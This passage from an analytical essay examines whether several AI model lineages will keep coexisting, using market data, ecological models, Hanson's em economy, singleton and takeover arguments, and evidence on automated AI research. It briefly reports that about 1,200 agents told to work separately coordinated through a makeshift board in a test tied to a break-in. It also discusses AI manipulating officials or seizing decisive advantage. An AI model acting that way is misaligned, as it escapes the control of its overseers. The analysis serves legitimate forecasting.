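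National policy does little to explain why the leaders coexist. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are all American and compete for the same American customers. Several lineages also persist on OpenRouter and Hugging Face, where Chinese and Western models compete directly. Policy matters more for how some Chinese developers pay for training, and new restrictions in Washington or Beijing could make it matter more.

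Most of these data also cover China's domestic market poorly or not at all, so a lineage that looks marginal in them could have a large and secure base there.

### Why three years is too short

Exclusion can take longer than the whole history of this market. In the Lotka–Volterra example where both competition coefficients are 0.9, a rare second competitor shrinks at 0.125 times its maximum growth rate. If that rate is 1 per year, its population after t years is:

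N(t) = N(0) × e^(−0.125t)

Its population halves about every 5.5 years (ln 2/0.125). After three years, 69 percent remains, and it takes more than 18 years to fall by nine-tenths.

AI companies may grow faster than that. OpenAI's revenue growth in 2025 corresponds to a continuous rate of 1.26 per year, and Anthropic's 14-fold growth to 2.64. The losing competitor would halve every 4.4 years at OpenAI's rate, or every 2.1 years at Anthropic's. These rates are only rough substitutes for the maximum growth rate in the equations, because both companies already had competitors and the market was expanding.

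Slow exclusion is also hard to tell from slow recovery. With coefficients of 0.75 instead of 0.9, the second competitor would grow when rare, and the two would coexist. If the second competitor started with 5 percent of the market and its share changed in proportion to its population, it would have about 6.0 percent after three years, compared with 3.4 percent if it were being excluded. Claude's share of chatbot web traffic once rose by more than that difference of about 2.6 percentage points in a single month.

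Frequent releases make the problem worse. In the example with a growth rate of 1, if a developer has the better model for three months before a rival overtakes it, the rival shrinks by only 3 percent in that time. The advantage then passes to the rival, and the process reverses.

Market shares can change much faster where customers can switch easily. Llama, for example, dropped out of OpenRouter's ten most used open-weight models within seven months. Three years of aggregator records therefore contain more evidence than three years of consumer habits, and the aggregator records mostly show turnover.

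An analyst could have drawn opposite conclusions about the market from records that ended a year apart. In September 2023 Korinek and Vipra described a market in which GPT-4 had a large technical lead. Fourteen months later, 16 developers had models that ranked above the original GPT-4. Korinek and Vipra also cite an estimate that OpenAI's models, including those sold through Microsoft, accounted for 69 percent of spending on generative AI at the end of 2023, which implies an effective number of about 2. Menlo's later figures cover only API spending and so aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that concentration fell until 2025 and then rose again.

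### Why economists expect concentration

Korinek and Vipra begin their argument for concentration with costs. A developer must pay to train a model before anybody uses it, while serving each additional customer costs comparatively little. This favors large developers. If training costs $10 billion, a developer with 100 million customers has to recover $100 from each, but one with 10 million has to recover $1,000. Large developers also benefit because the same model can write code, plan holidays and check documents, which lets them spread training costs over many markets.

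Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate that spending on computing for the most advanced models grew about threefold a year over 15 years. If sales stayed the same, fewer and fewer developers could afford to compete, and the market would approach a natural monopoly, where one company can serve everyone more cheaply than several. But sales are growing too, and Korinek and Vipra didn't know whether spending or sales would grow faster.

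Since then, sales have roughly matched or outpaced that cost trend. OpenAI's revenue rose 3.5-fold in 2025 and would rise another 2.7-fold in 2026 if it meets its forecast of $35 billion. Anthropic's grew much faster. This may be why the leading group hasn't shrunk, even though smaller developers have left. Mistral and Amazon's large open-weight models are evidence against the cost argument, but neither company has shown that it can match the best closed models.

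Usage data could add to the advantage of size, as it might in coding. *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026) models a loop in which a better model attracts more users, whose data helps improve it further. The industry passes a tipping point and moves towards natural monopoly when usage data improves models quickly enough relative to how fast the data loses value. The paper argues that newer training methods, which rely on human feedback and model-written text, push the market past this point.

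The cases don't show this happening yet. ChatGPT has had the largest audience since 2022, but OpenAI lost first place on Arena in 2024 and ChatGPT's share of users has fallen since. Korinek and Vipra themselves doubt that user data is the main source of better models. They cite work by the economist Joshua Gans showing that followers can benefit more than leaders from extra data if each batch adds much less than the one before.

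A customer's experience with a model may matter more. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) assumes that a company gets better at adapting a developer's model the longer it uses it. This favors the existing supplier, but much less if the company can apply its experience to another model. Cursor was able to do this, since its training method worked on both Qwen and Kimi and its harness later moved to Grok. Xu and colleagues also find that a merger between developer and customer can tie the customer to the developer's model even when a rival would be cheaper to adapt. SpaceX's purchase of Cursor may have had this effect.

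Korinek and Vipra also warn that a leader whose models help build their successors could keep widening its lead. The public leaderboards show no such trend so far.

Convergence also depends on how varied customers are. In Wei, Shi and Zhang's *Market Games for Generative Models* (2026), competing platforms each choose one model, and users go to the platform whose model suits them best. Suppose one model leads every rival by at least ρ among the largest group of users, and its scores differ from any rival's by at most Γ among everyone else. All platforms can then settle on that model if the largest group's share of users, π, is big enough:

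π ≥ 1 − 1/(1 + 2Γ/ρ)

If ρ and Γ are equal, the largest group must make up at least two-thirds of users. Coding may come close to that share among businesses, since engineering teams account for 72 percent of the AI spending that Ramp can assign to a department. If π is 0.72, the condition holds as long as Γ is no more than about 1.3 times ρ. Nobody has measured ρ or Γ for real models, and products such as Copilot offer several models at once. Still, the result suggests that small differences in other uses won't necessarily protect a lineage if one use dominates spending.

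### What switching and multihoming can prevent

*Contested Ground* (Asoni, Farronato and colleagues, 2025) makes the main case against concentration by comparing generative AI with the search engines and social networks of the 2000s. It argues that three conditions helped a few companies dominate those markets: users attracted other users, usage data improved the service, and the price was zero, so newcomers couldn't undercut it. It finds all three weak or absent in generative AI. For instance, a person gains little when a friend joins ChatGPT, and running a model costs enough that developers charge for the better ones.

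The argument about prices works better for businesses than for consumers. Most people use ChatGPT for free, and OpenAI began showing advertisements in February 2026, which makes it more like a search engine or social network. Open weights are usually free too. Consumer sessions and open-weight derivatives are among the most concentrated measures in the six cases, as one would expect if newcomers struggle to compete with a free product. But spending on coding tools is also highly concentrated, and those tools can be expensive, so free products can't be the whole explanation.

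Asoni and colleagues also surveyed 323 people, many of them senior managers. Of the 281 who answered a question about models, 80.4 percent said their organization used more than one, and 38.4 percent said it used at least four. The authors interpret this as a way to avoid depending on one supplier. But they recruited respondents through the mailing list of a Harvard institute for digital research, and only 0.5 percent of the people they contacted took part, so the respondents were probably unusually interested in AI. Three of the authors work for a consultancy and have advised technology companies, including Microsoft, on competition cases. The fourth joined an Anthropic advisory council after the team had collected the data.

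The six cases suggest that multihoming is common but often shallow. Most of the Azure customers that used several models relied almost entirely on one, and few American consumers regularly used a second app. Ramp's figures are stronger evidence of multihoming, since about half of the businesses that paid Anthropic or OpenAI paid both. Such customers can quickly shift spending if one supplier raises its prices or falls behind.

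Easy switching makes it harder for a leading developer to lock in its customers, but it can also leave its rivals with too little revenue to keep competing. Korinek and Vipra noted in 2024 that the best models were so similar, and price competition so fierce, that developers could barely cover the cost of running them. Developers in that position have nothing left to pay for training. In digital platform markets, years of such losses left only one or a few companies. Anthropic's operating profit in the second quarter of 2026 shows that a developer can get out of this position, though the company was back to a small loss three months later.

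## How far the record extends to self-copying AI systems

People and companies chose nearly all of the AI use counted so far. Future AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision, might instead start copies of themselves and pay for the computing power out of what the copies earn. Anyone who expects several lineages to survive in that world because several survive today relies on three premises:

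1. Several lineages coexist now.
2. Identifiable mechanisms sustain them.
3. Those mechanisms will still operate when AI agents copy themselves and compete for computing power.

Model lineages do coexist, but the causes are less certain. Market growth, varied tastes, outside funding, frequent releases, copying by followers and political demand all seem to keep lineages alive. But no lineage clearly passes the rarity test, so some may be slowly declining. Whether these mechanisms would also work among self-copying agents depends on the mechanism.

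### What copying would select for

A lineage can already multiply quickly. A company that runs a thousand Claude agents at once is running a thousand copies of the same weights, but those copies run because someone wanted the work and agreed to pay for it. A self-copying agent would multiply whenever a copy earned more than it cost to run, whether or not customers liked the product or investors believed in its developer.

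The most detailed picture of such an economy, Hanson's *The Age of Em* (2016), is about copied people. Hanson imagines that engineers can scan a human brain and run it on a computer as an emulation, or "em". An employer can train one em for a job and copy it a million times. New copies keep appearing as long as the job pays more than a copy costs to run, so pay falls. Once about 1,000 people have become ems, Hanson expects almost all wages to be within a factor of four of the cost of hardware and utilities.

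Hanson gave Gizmodo a more exact version, in which the wage for a type of job has three parts:

w = h + T/n + c

Here h is the cost of the hardware, T is the cost of training an em for the job, and n is the number of trained copies that share the training cost. The last term, c, is the extra payoff needed to get two productive ems to compete for the job.

Suppose hardware costs $1,000 a month per copy and training costs the equivalent of $1 million a month in total. With a million copies, training adds only $1 to each copy's monthly cost, so a system that is slightly cheaper to run could take over the job. With 100 copies, training adds $10,000 to each. Few competitors would pay to train a second system for such a small job, but different jobs could go to different specialists. Niches would therefore be most likely to survive in small, unusual tasks.

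Competition this harsh can leave more than one winner. Hanson calls all the copies of one person a clan, roughly the equivalent of a lineage of AI models, and expects most wages to go to the 1,000 most productive clans. If those clans had equal shares, the effective number of lineages would be 1,000, compared with at most 6 on any measure in the six AI cases.

AI markets would probably support far fewer lineages than Hanson's em economy. That economy starts with billions of different human minds that nobody had to design, whereas a developer must pay to train each leading model. Hanson also assumes that engineers can make only a limited set of adjustments to an em, so one clan can't acquire another's talent. AI developers can train on a rival's output, which helps trailing developers survive but also makes their models more alike. Finally, Hanson assumes that other kinds of AI would be less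 than halfway to human abilities when ems arrived, but capable language models have come first.

Even 1,000 clans might differ little in temperament. In a 2016 critique on Econlib, the economist Bryan Caplan argued that employers would mostly copy humble workaholics with little personal life, who would serve without complaint. If AI agents were selected in the same way, several lineages could survive with the same temperament.

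Hanson also expects common clans to know one another well and to discriminate against rarer ones, the opposite of what the rarity test requires. Something similar could happen among AI agents if their owners trusted only models with a long record of doing the same work.

### Which differences would still matter

Demand would probably become less varied. Hanson predicts less product variety and firms that care more about cost relative to novelty. A person may keep using ChatGPT out of habit, but an agent that buys work from other agents could test ten models on the same task and hire the cheapest one that passes. Customers who buy models through aggregators can already do something similar, and the lead changes often on those platforms.

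Some tasks would still differ in the speed and location they require. Running an em faster costs proportionally more, so Hanson expects managers to run fast and many other workers to run slowly. Ems running at 1,000 times human speed would also notice signal delays beyond about 15 kilometers. But one clan could supply both fast and slow workers, and one AI model can run in every city. These differences divide up the work without reserving any of it for a particular lineage. Differences in model size had a similar effect among open-weight families.

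A more promising difference is in how workers think. Hanson expects successful teams to combine varied information sources and thinking styles, and employers to copy whole teams. A rare clan could then spread as part of a good team even if it would lose on its own. The AI equivalent might be a programming agent from one lineage and a reviewer from another. The reviewer would be worth using only if it caught mistakes that a second copy of the programmer would miss, but models from different developers often make the same mistakes.

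Copies of one model might also cooperate with each other, in which case a million agents could amount to a handful of independent actors. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes the test that led to the break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI had assigned about 1,200 of its agents to work separately, but they coordinated through a makeshift message board. The agents had similar tasks, so they might have cooperated even if they had come from different lineages.

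### Faster copying, faster exclusion

In the earlier Lotka–Volterra example, the weaker competitor's population takes eight times as long to halve as it would to double under ideal conditions. If agents could double in three weeks, about as fast as Hanson expects the whole em economy to double, a losing lineage would halve in 24 weeks at the same ratio, compared with more than five years in that example. If agents could double in a day, the losing lineage would halve in eight days.

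At that speed, new releases would protect trailing lineages much less. Developers now often overtake one another before customers finish moving to the previous leader. If the best agents could fill the available computers in a week, and the next important release were three months away, every other lineage might have stopped running by then. This reverses the plankton argument, because conditions would change much more slowly than the competitors reproduced.

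Unlike *P. caudatum*, a stored model can return, because its developer can keep the weights and start new copies if prices change. But an inactive lineage has no income to pay for a successor, so a wealthy parent company might matter even more than it does today.

Market growth would also stop protecting lineages that were losing market share once copies had filled the available chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's computing power quadrupled in 2024 and again in 2025. That is extremely fast for an industry that has to build data centers, but much slower than software can be copied.

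### Bostrom's singleton and Hanson's reply

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the best-known case for a singleton in his 2014 book Superintelligence. He compares the length of the takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it, with the leading project's head start. Leading projects in major technologies have usually been a few months to a few years ahead, so if takeoff lasts only days or weeks, the leader will probably finish before anyone else begins.

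The leader would then have a decisive strategic advantage, a technological lead large enough to dominate the world. Bostrom thought an AI would be more likely than a human government to use this advantage, since it might lack the caution and internal divisions that restrain governments. If takeoff lasted many years, several projects would probably go through it at the same time.

In 2008, Hanson argued that a sudden takeover was unlikely, in a debate on the blog Overcoming Bias with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI risk. Yudkowsky expected that an AI able to improve its own design could quickly surpass everyone else. Hanson replied that progress mostly comes from many small innovations spread across many organizations, which trade with and learn from each other. Farming and industry had transformed the world without leaving one small group in control, and Hanson saw no strong reason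 to expect AI to be different.

One version of this reply is that no project can pull away unless it innovates faster than the rest of the world combined. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, showed that this doesn't follow. The leader can use everyone's published ideas as well as its own secrets, and no rival has access to the other rivals' secrets.

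Suppose the world publishes 100 useful ideas a year, and the leading project finds 12 more and the second project 10, which each keeps secret. After three years the leader has 336 ideas and the second project has 330, so the leader is ahead even though it found far fewer ideas than everyone else combined.

But that lead is tiny in time. The second project gains 110 ideas a year, so it needs only 20 days to find six more. If nobody published, the totals would be 36 and 30, and the second project would need more than seven months to find the same six ideas. When most progress comes from shared ideas, faster progress shortens the leader's head start. Kokotajlo later acknowledged in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* that the original argument had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time.

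Much therefore depends on how much of the leader's progress comes from its own unpublished work. AI systems that do research could raise that share, because a developer can run as many copies of its best AI researcher as its chips allow. Chan and colleagues estimate that if AI reached expert level at today's running costs, one leading developer's computers could do the work of at least millions of top human researchers.

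### Could automated research let one developer pull away?

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) sets out the strongest version of this view. It argues that once AI systems do all the research, the best system makes the fastest progress, so any gap can only grow and even a small lead becomes insurmountable. This repeats part of Kokotajlo's mistake, because if a follower goes through the same acceleration three months later, it remains three months behind even though the gap in capability grows.

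Chan and colleagues, who include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, think a runaway acceleration is possible but uncertain. It depends on whether better AI researchers can outpace the growing difficulty of finding new ideas, a balance measured by a quantity called r. Progress slows down if r is below 1 and keeps accelerating if r is above 1. Estimates from three subfields of AI range from 1.2 to 1.9. At those values, with research fully automated and no other bottleneck, progress would be ten times as fast after about 18 months. A follower three months behind would then lack advances that take two and a half years at today's pace.

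Other bottlenecks are likely, however. Researchers need chips to test ideas, data may run short, some tasks may be hard to automate, and a large training run can take three months or more. Each would give followers time to catch up, unless the leader had found a way around it and kept the method secret.

How much power concentrates also depends on what AI improves. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* argues that rapid progress in software alone would by default concentrate power in one company or country, since a single organization can improve software on its own. If progress also depended on making better chips and building more factories, it would involve many industries and countries.

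### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best evidence of acceleration inside a developer comes from METR, which evaluates AI systems. Its staff worked at Anthropic for 11 weeks up to October 29, 2026, interviewed about 15 employees, and studied internal data on test scores, computing power and AI use. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarizes METR's estimate that, on well-specified tasks, Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

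The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of Epoch AI's Capabilities Index. Scores on it rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration, and is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause it.

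If METR is right, AI must have sped up Anthropic's researchers by much more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. A model's capability depends on the computing power used to train it and the efficiency of the software. If software had supplied between half and two-thirds of earlier progress, and computing power kept growing at its old rate, software would have to improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the overall rate of progress.

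Researchers also need to run experiments. If labor and experiments matter equally, and only labor increases, labor has to grow by the square of the desired speed-up. Cotra allows for a software speed-up of 2 to 3, which requires 4 to 9 times as much labor, and then raises the estimate to about 10 because ideas get harder to find. Anthropic's staff informally report a similar figure, about 12, but people are often poor judges of their own productivity.

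In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) objects that a company with faster researchers would also give them more chips for experiments. He calculates that AI then accounts for less than half of the acceleration. The calculation uses a model in which software progress is proportional to labor^0.55 × compute^0.45. To improve software 2.5 times as fast through labor alone, a company would need 5.3 times as much labor. If it also tripled the computing power for experiments, it would need only 2.2 times as much labor.

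This disagreement matters for rivals. A leader could multiply its research labor by running more copies of its best model, and that would be enough if labor were all that counted. If experiments count nearly as much, the leader must also win chips that its rivals want for their own experiments.

METR's findings don't show whether Anthropic is pulling ahead of its competitors, because METR studied only one developer. Google and OpenAI also use AI throughout their research, according to Chan and colleagues, and may have accelerated too. The measured acceleration fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers, but METR suggested explanations unrelated to competition between them. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than others.

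Anthropic also prevented METR from publishing most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) quotes the company's reason, which was to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Kokotajlo's model describes this kind of hoarding. Withholding the evidence shows that Anthropic thinks its rivals lack something useful, though outsiders can't judge how useful it is.

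### A three-month lag at twice the pace

Suppose the leading developer improves by 2 points a month on some test and a follower is three months behind, so the gap is 6 points. The leader then doubles its pace to 4 points a month. How the gap changes depends on when, or whether, the follower speeds up too.

| What the follower does | Gap after a year | How long ago the leader was at the follower's level |
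|---|---|---|
| Doubles its pace three months after the leader | 12 points | 3 months |
| Doubles its pace at the same time, using shared ideas | 6 points | 1.5 months |
| Stays at the old pace | 30 points | 7.5 months |

If a follower stays three months behind the leader, doubling the pace of progress doubles the gap in capability between them. A wider gap on a leaderboard is therefore not enough to show that the leader is moving out of the follower's reach. A lag that keeps lengthening would be much better evidence.

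By late 2026, there was no clear sign that one developer was steadily widening its lead. The lag of open-weight models behind closed ones showed no trend, and Google, OpenAI and Anthropic still traded the lead among closed developers. At least for released models, these comparisons are also consistent with the leader and its followers all speeding up.

A three-month lead might still become dangerous if progress were fast enough. Kokotajlo guesses that a country 30 years ahead of everyone else during the Industrial Revolution could have conquered the world. If progress were 10 to 100 times as fast as it was then, the equivalent lead would be three years to about four months. By the same reasoning, a three-month lead would be enough only if progress were 120 times as fast. METR measured a doubling of one company's recent progress on test tasks, but that result can't be converted to this scale.

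Kokotajlo's guess is about war between states. Besides a better model, an AI developer would need to keep its secrets long enough, find money while withholding its best products, and obtain enough chips to run the model at scale. The model would also have to change things outside the laboratory, and Chan and colleagues point out that even a superhuman AI would have to wait for experiments, supply chains and regulators. Rivals could meanwhile pool their resources, though Kokotajlo thinks a coalition would find it harder to share AI research than the benefits of trade.

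A lead in hacking or persuasion might need less of this, because an AI can do both through a computer. Chan and colleagues warn that a state could turn a modest lead in cyberspace into a decisive one, or that a company with secret access to a powerful model could manipulate important officials. A lineage could gain political control this way without first winning the market.

### Computing power as the limiting resource

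Self-copying agents would compete above all for chips, as Gause's protozoa competed for bacteria. Epoch AI estimates how much computing power five leading developers used in December 2025, measured in equivalents of Nvidia's H100 chip. Each estimate has an interval with a 90 percent chance of containing the true value.

| Developer | Median estimate | 90 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
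| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

By the median estimates, the effective number of developers among these five is 4.5, so computing power was spread more evenly than consumer sessions or spending on coding tools. It also changed quickly, and these figures were a year old by the end of 2026. OpenAI planned to roughly triple its spending on compute that year, and Anthropic was also buying more.

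Developers don't own all the chips they use, and OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Those five companies, and SpaceX to a smaller extent, can influence which lineages multiply.

A company that owns both chips and a model can protect the model by reserving chips for it. Google could do this for Gemini even if Claude would earn more on those chips, just as it reserves its search page for Gemini today. This protection would survive the move to self-copying agents better than customer loyalty would, because it depends on ownership and doesn't require anyone to prefer the model. It would last only as long as the owner was willing to give up the extra income.

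Rented chips are more likely to go to the lineage that earns the most from them. If a copy of one model earned $1.20 for every dollar of computing and a copy of another earned $1.05, the first model's owner could offer a higher rent and take over the chips running the second when their rental contract ended. Anthropic's usage limits may now send some programmers to Codex, but a chip shortage helps rivals in this way only while the leader can't outbid them for chips.

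The leader could also expand without taking chips directly from other leading developers. Most AI computing power probably doesn't go to frontier AI, according to Epoch AI. Highly profitable agents could buy much of the computing power that now runs other software, so the current shares among the five developers don't limit how far one lineage could grow.

Investment now lets a developer survive for years while spending more than it earns. If agents could earn a return within days, investors would have a stronger reason to pay for more copies of the most profitable lineage and less reason to wait for a less profitable one to improve.

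### Models that the public can't see

The public record leaves out models that developers use but haven't released, and such models could matter more as AI takes over research. Suppose the leader's released model is three months ahead of a follower's. If the leader holds its best model back for four months and the follower holds its own back for one, the follower's real lag is 3 + 4 − 1 = 6 months.

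In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could attribute the faster progress to a single jump. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) Recent unreleased models make that explanation hard to defend, and including them raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9.

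METR's visit narrowed this gap for one company but didn't close it. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out that METR didn't have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models. In a separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's July models posed little catastrophic risk, but thought they might already have crossed its early-warning threshold. A developer's own public account may therefore not settle the matter either.

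*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) draws on interviews with 25 researchers at leading companies and universities. Their most frequent concerns were concentrated power and rapid progress that outsiders can't see. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring companies to report how much of their research AI does and how fast their methods improve. Without comparable figures from several developers, outsiders could for months mistake one developer's growing private lead for stable coexistence.

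The time to collect such figures may be short. After METR's assessment, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that AI able to replace a company's human researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slowed down. The group's earlier forecasts gave later dates, and such a large change after one assessment of one company suggests that these dates are uncertain.

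### Forces outside the market

Antitrust law generally pushes towards more lineages. Courts can block a leader from buying its rivals or signing exclusive contracts, and can order it to share data. But courts are slow. In Google's search case, the remedies decision came 13 months after the main ruling. If AI progressed at twice its former pace, it would improve as much in those 13 months as it previously did in more than two years. Competition law could also discourage developers from agreeing to slow down, since competitors who jointly restrict what they produce can look like a cartel.

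State backing, such as spending on sovereign AI, pushes towards at least one lineage in each country that can afford it, but it can also reduce the number of lineages within a country. Kokotajlo imagines governments nationalizing leading AI companies and giving them practically unlimited money, which might leave smaller domestic developers without chips or staff. Chan and colleagues add that a government that expected a rival to gain a decisive military lead might threaten or attack that rival first.

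Security restrictions can favor a single lineage or help several survive. Keeping foreign developers away from the best models makes those models harder to copy, which tends to lengthen the followers' lag. A ban on foreign models in government work reserves customers for domestic models, even if they are worse. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* proposes spreading data centers and chip production across democratic countries and keeping frontier AI available to many parties. That would help more lineages survive, but it would also give more people access to dangerous capabilities.

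The effect of a voluntary delay depends on who delays and what they stop doing. If a leader three months ahead stops all its research for a month while the follower continues, its lead falls to about two months. If every developer stops for the same month, the order doesn't change. A leader that keeps researching and delays only a model's release would do little to preserve competition, because it keeps its real lead and may even extend it, since followers can't train on the output of an unreleased model. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reports that calls for a slowdown were already part of the background to METR's findings.

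Theft of weights gives more groups control of a leading model without adding a lineage. Kokotajlo notes that the Soviet Union had spies in the Manhattan Project but still needed four more years to build its first atomic bomb. A thief with a model's weights could skip most of the equivalent work and run the model as soon as it had enough chips. The leader would lose its monopoly on the model's capabilities, but the stolen copies would have the same faults as the original, so they would make poor checks on it. A single theft would also close the gap only temporarily. If the leader continued to improve by 4 points a month and the thief couldn't do its own research, the stolen model would be 12 points behind after three months.
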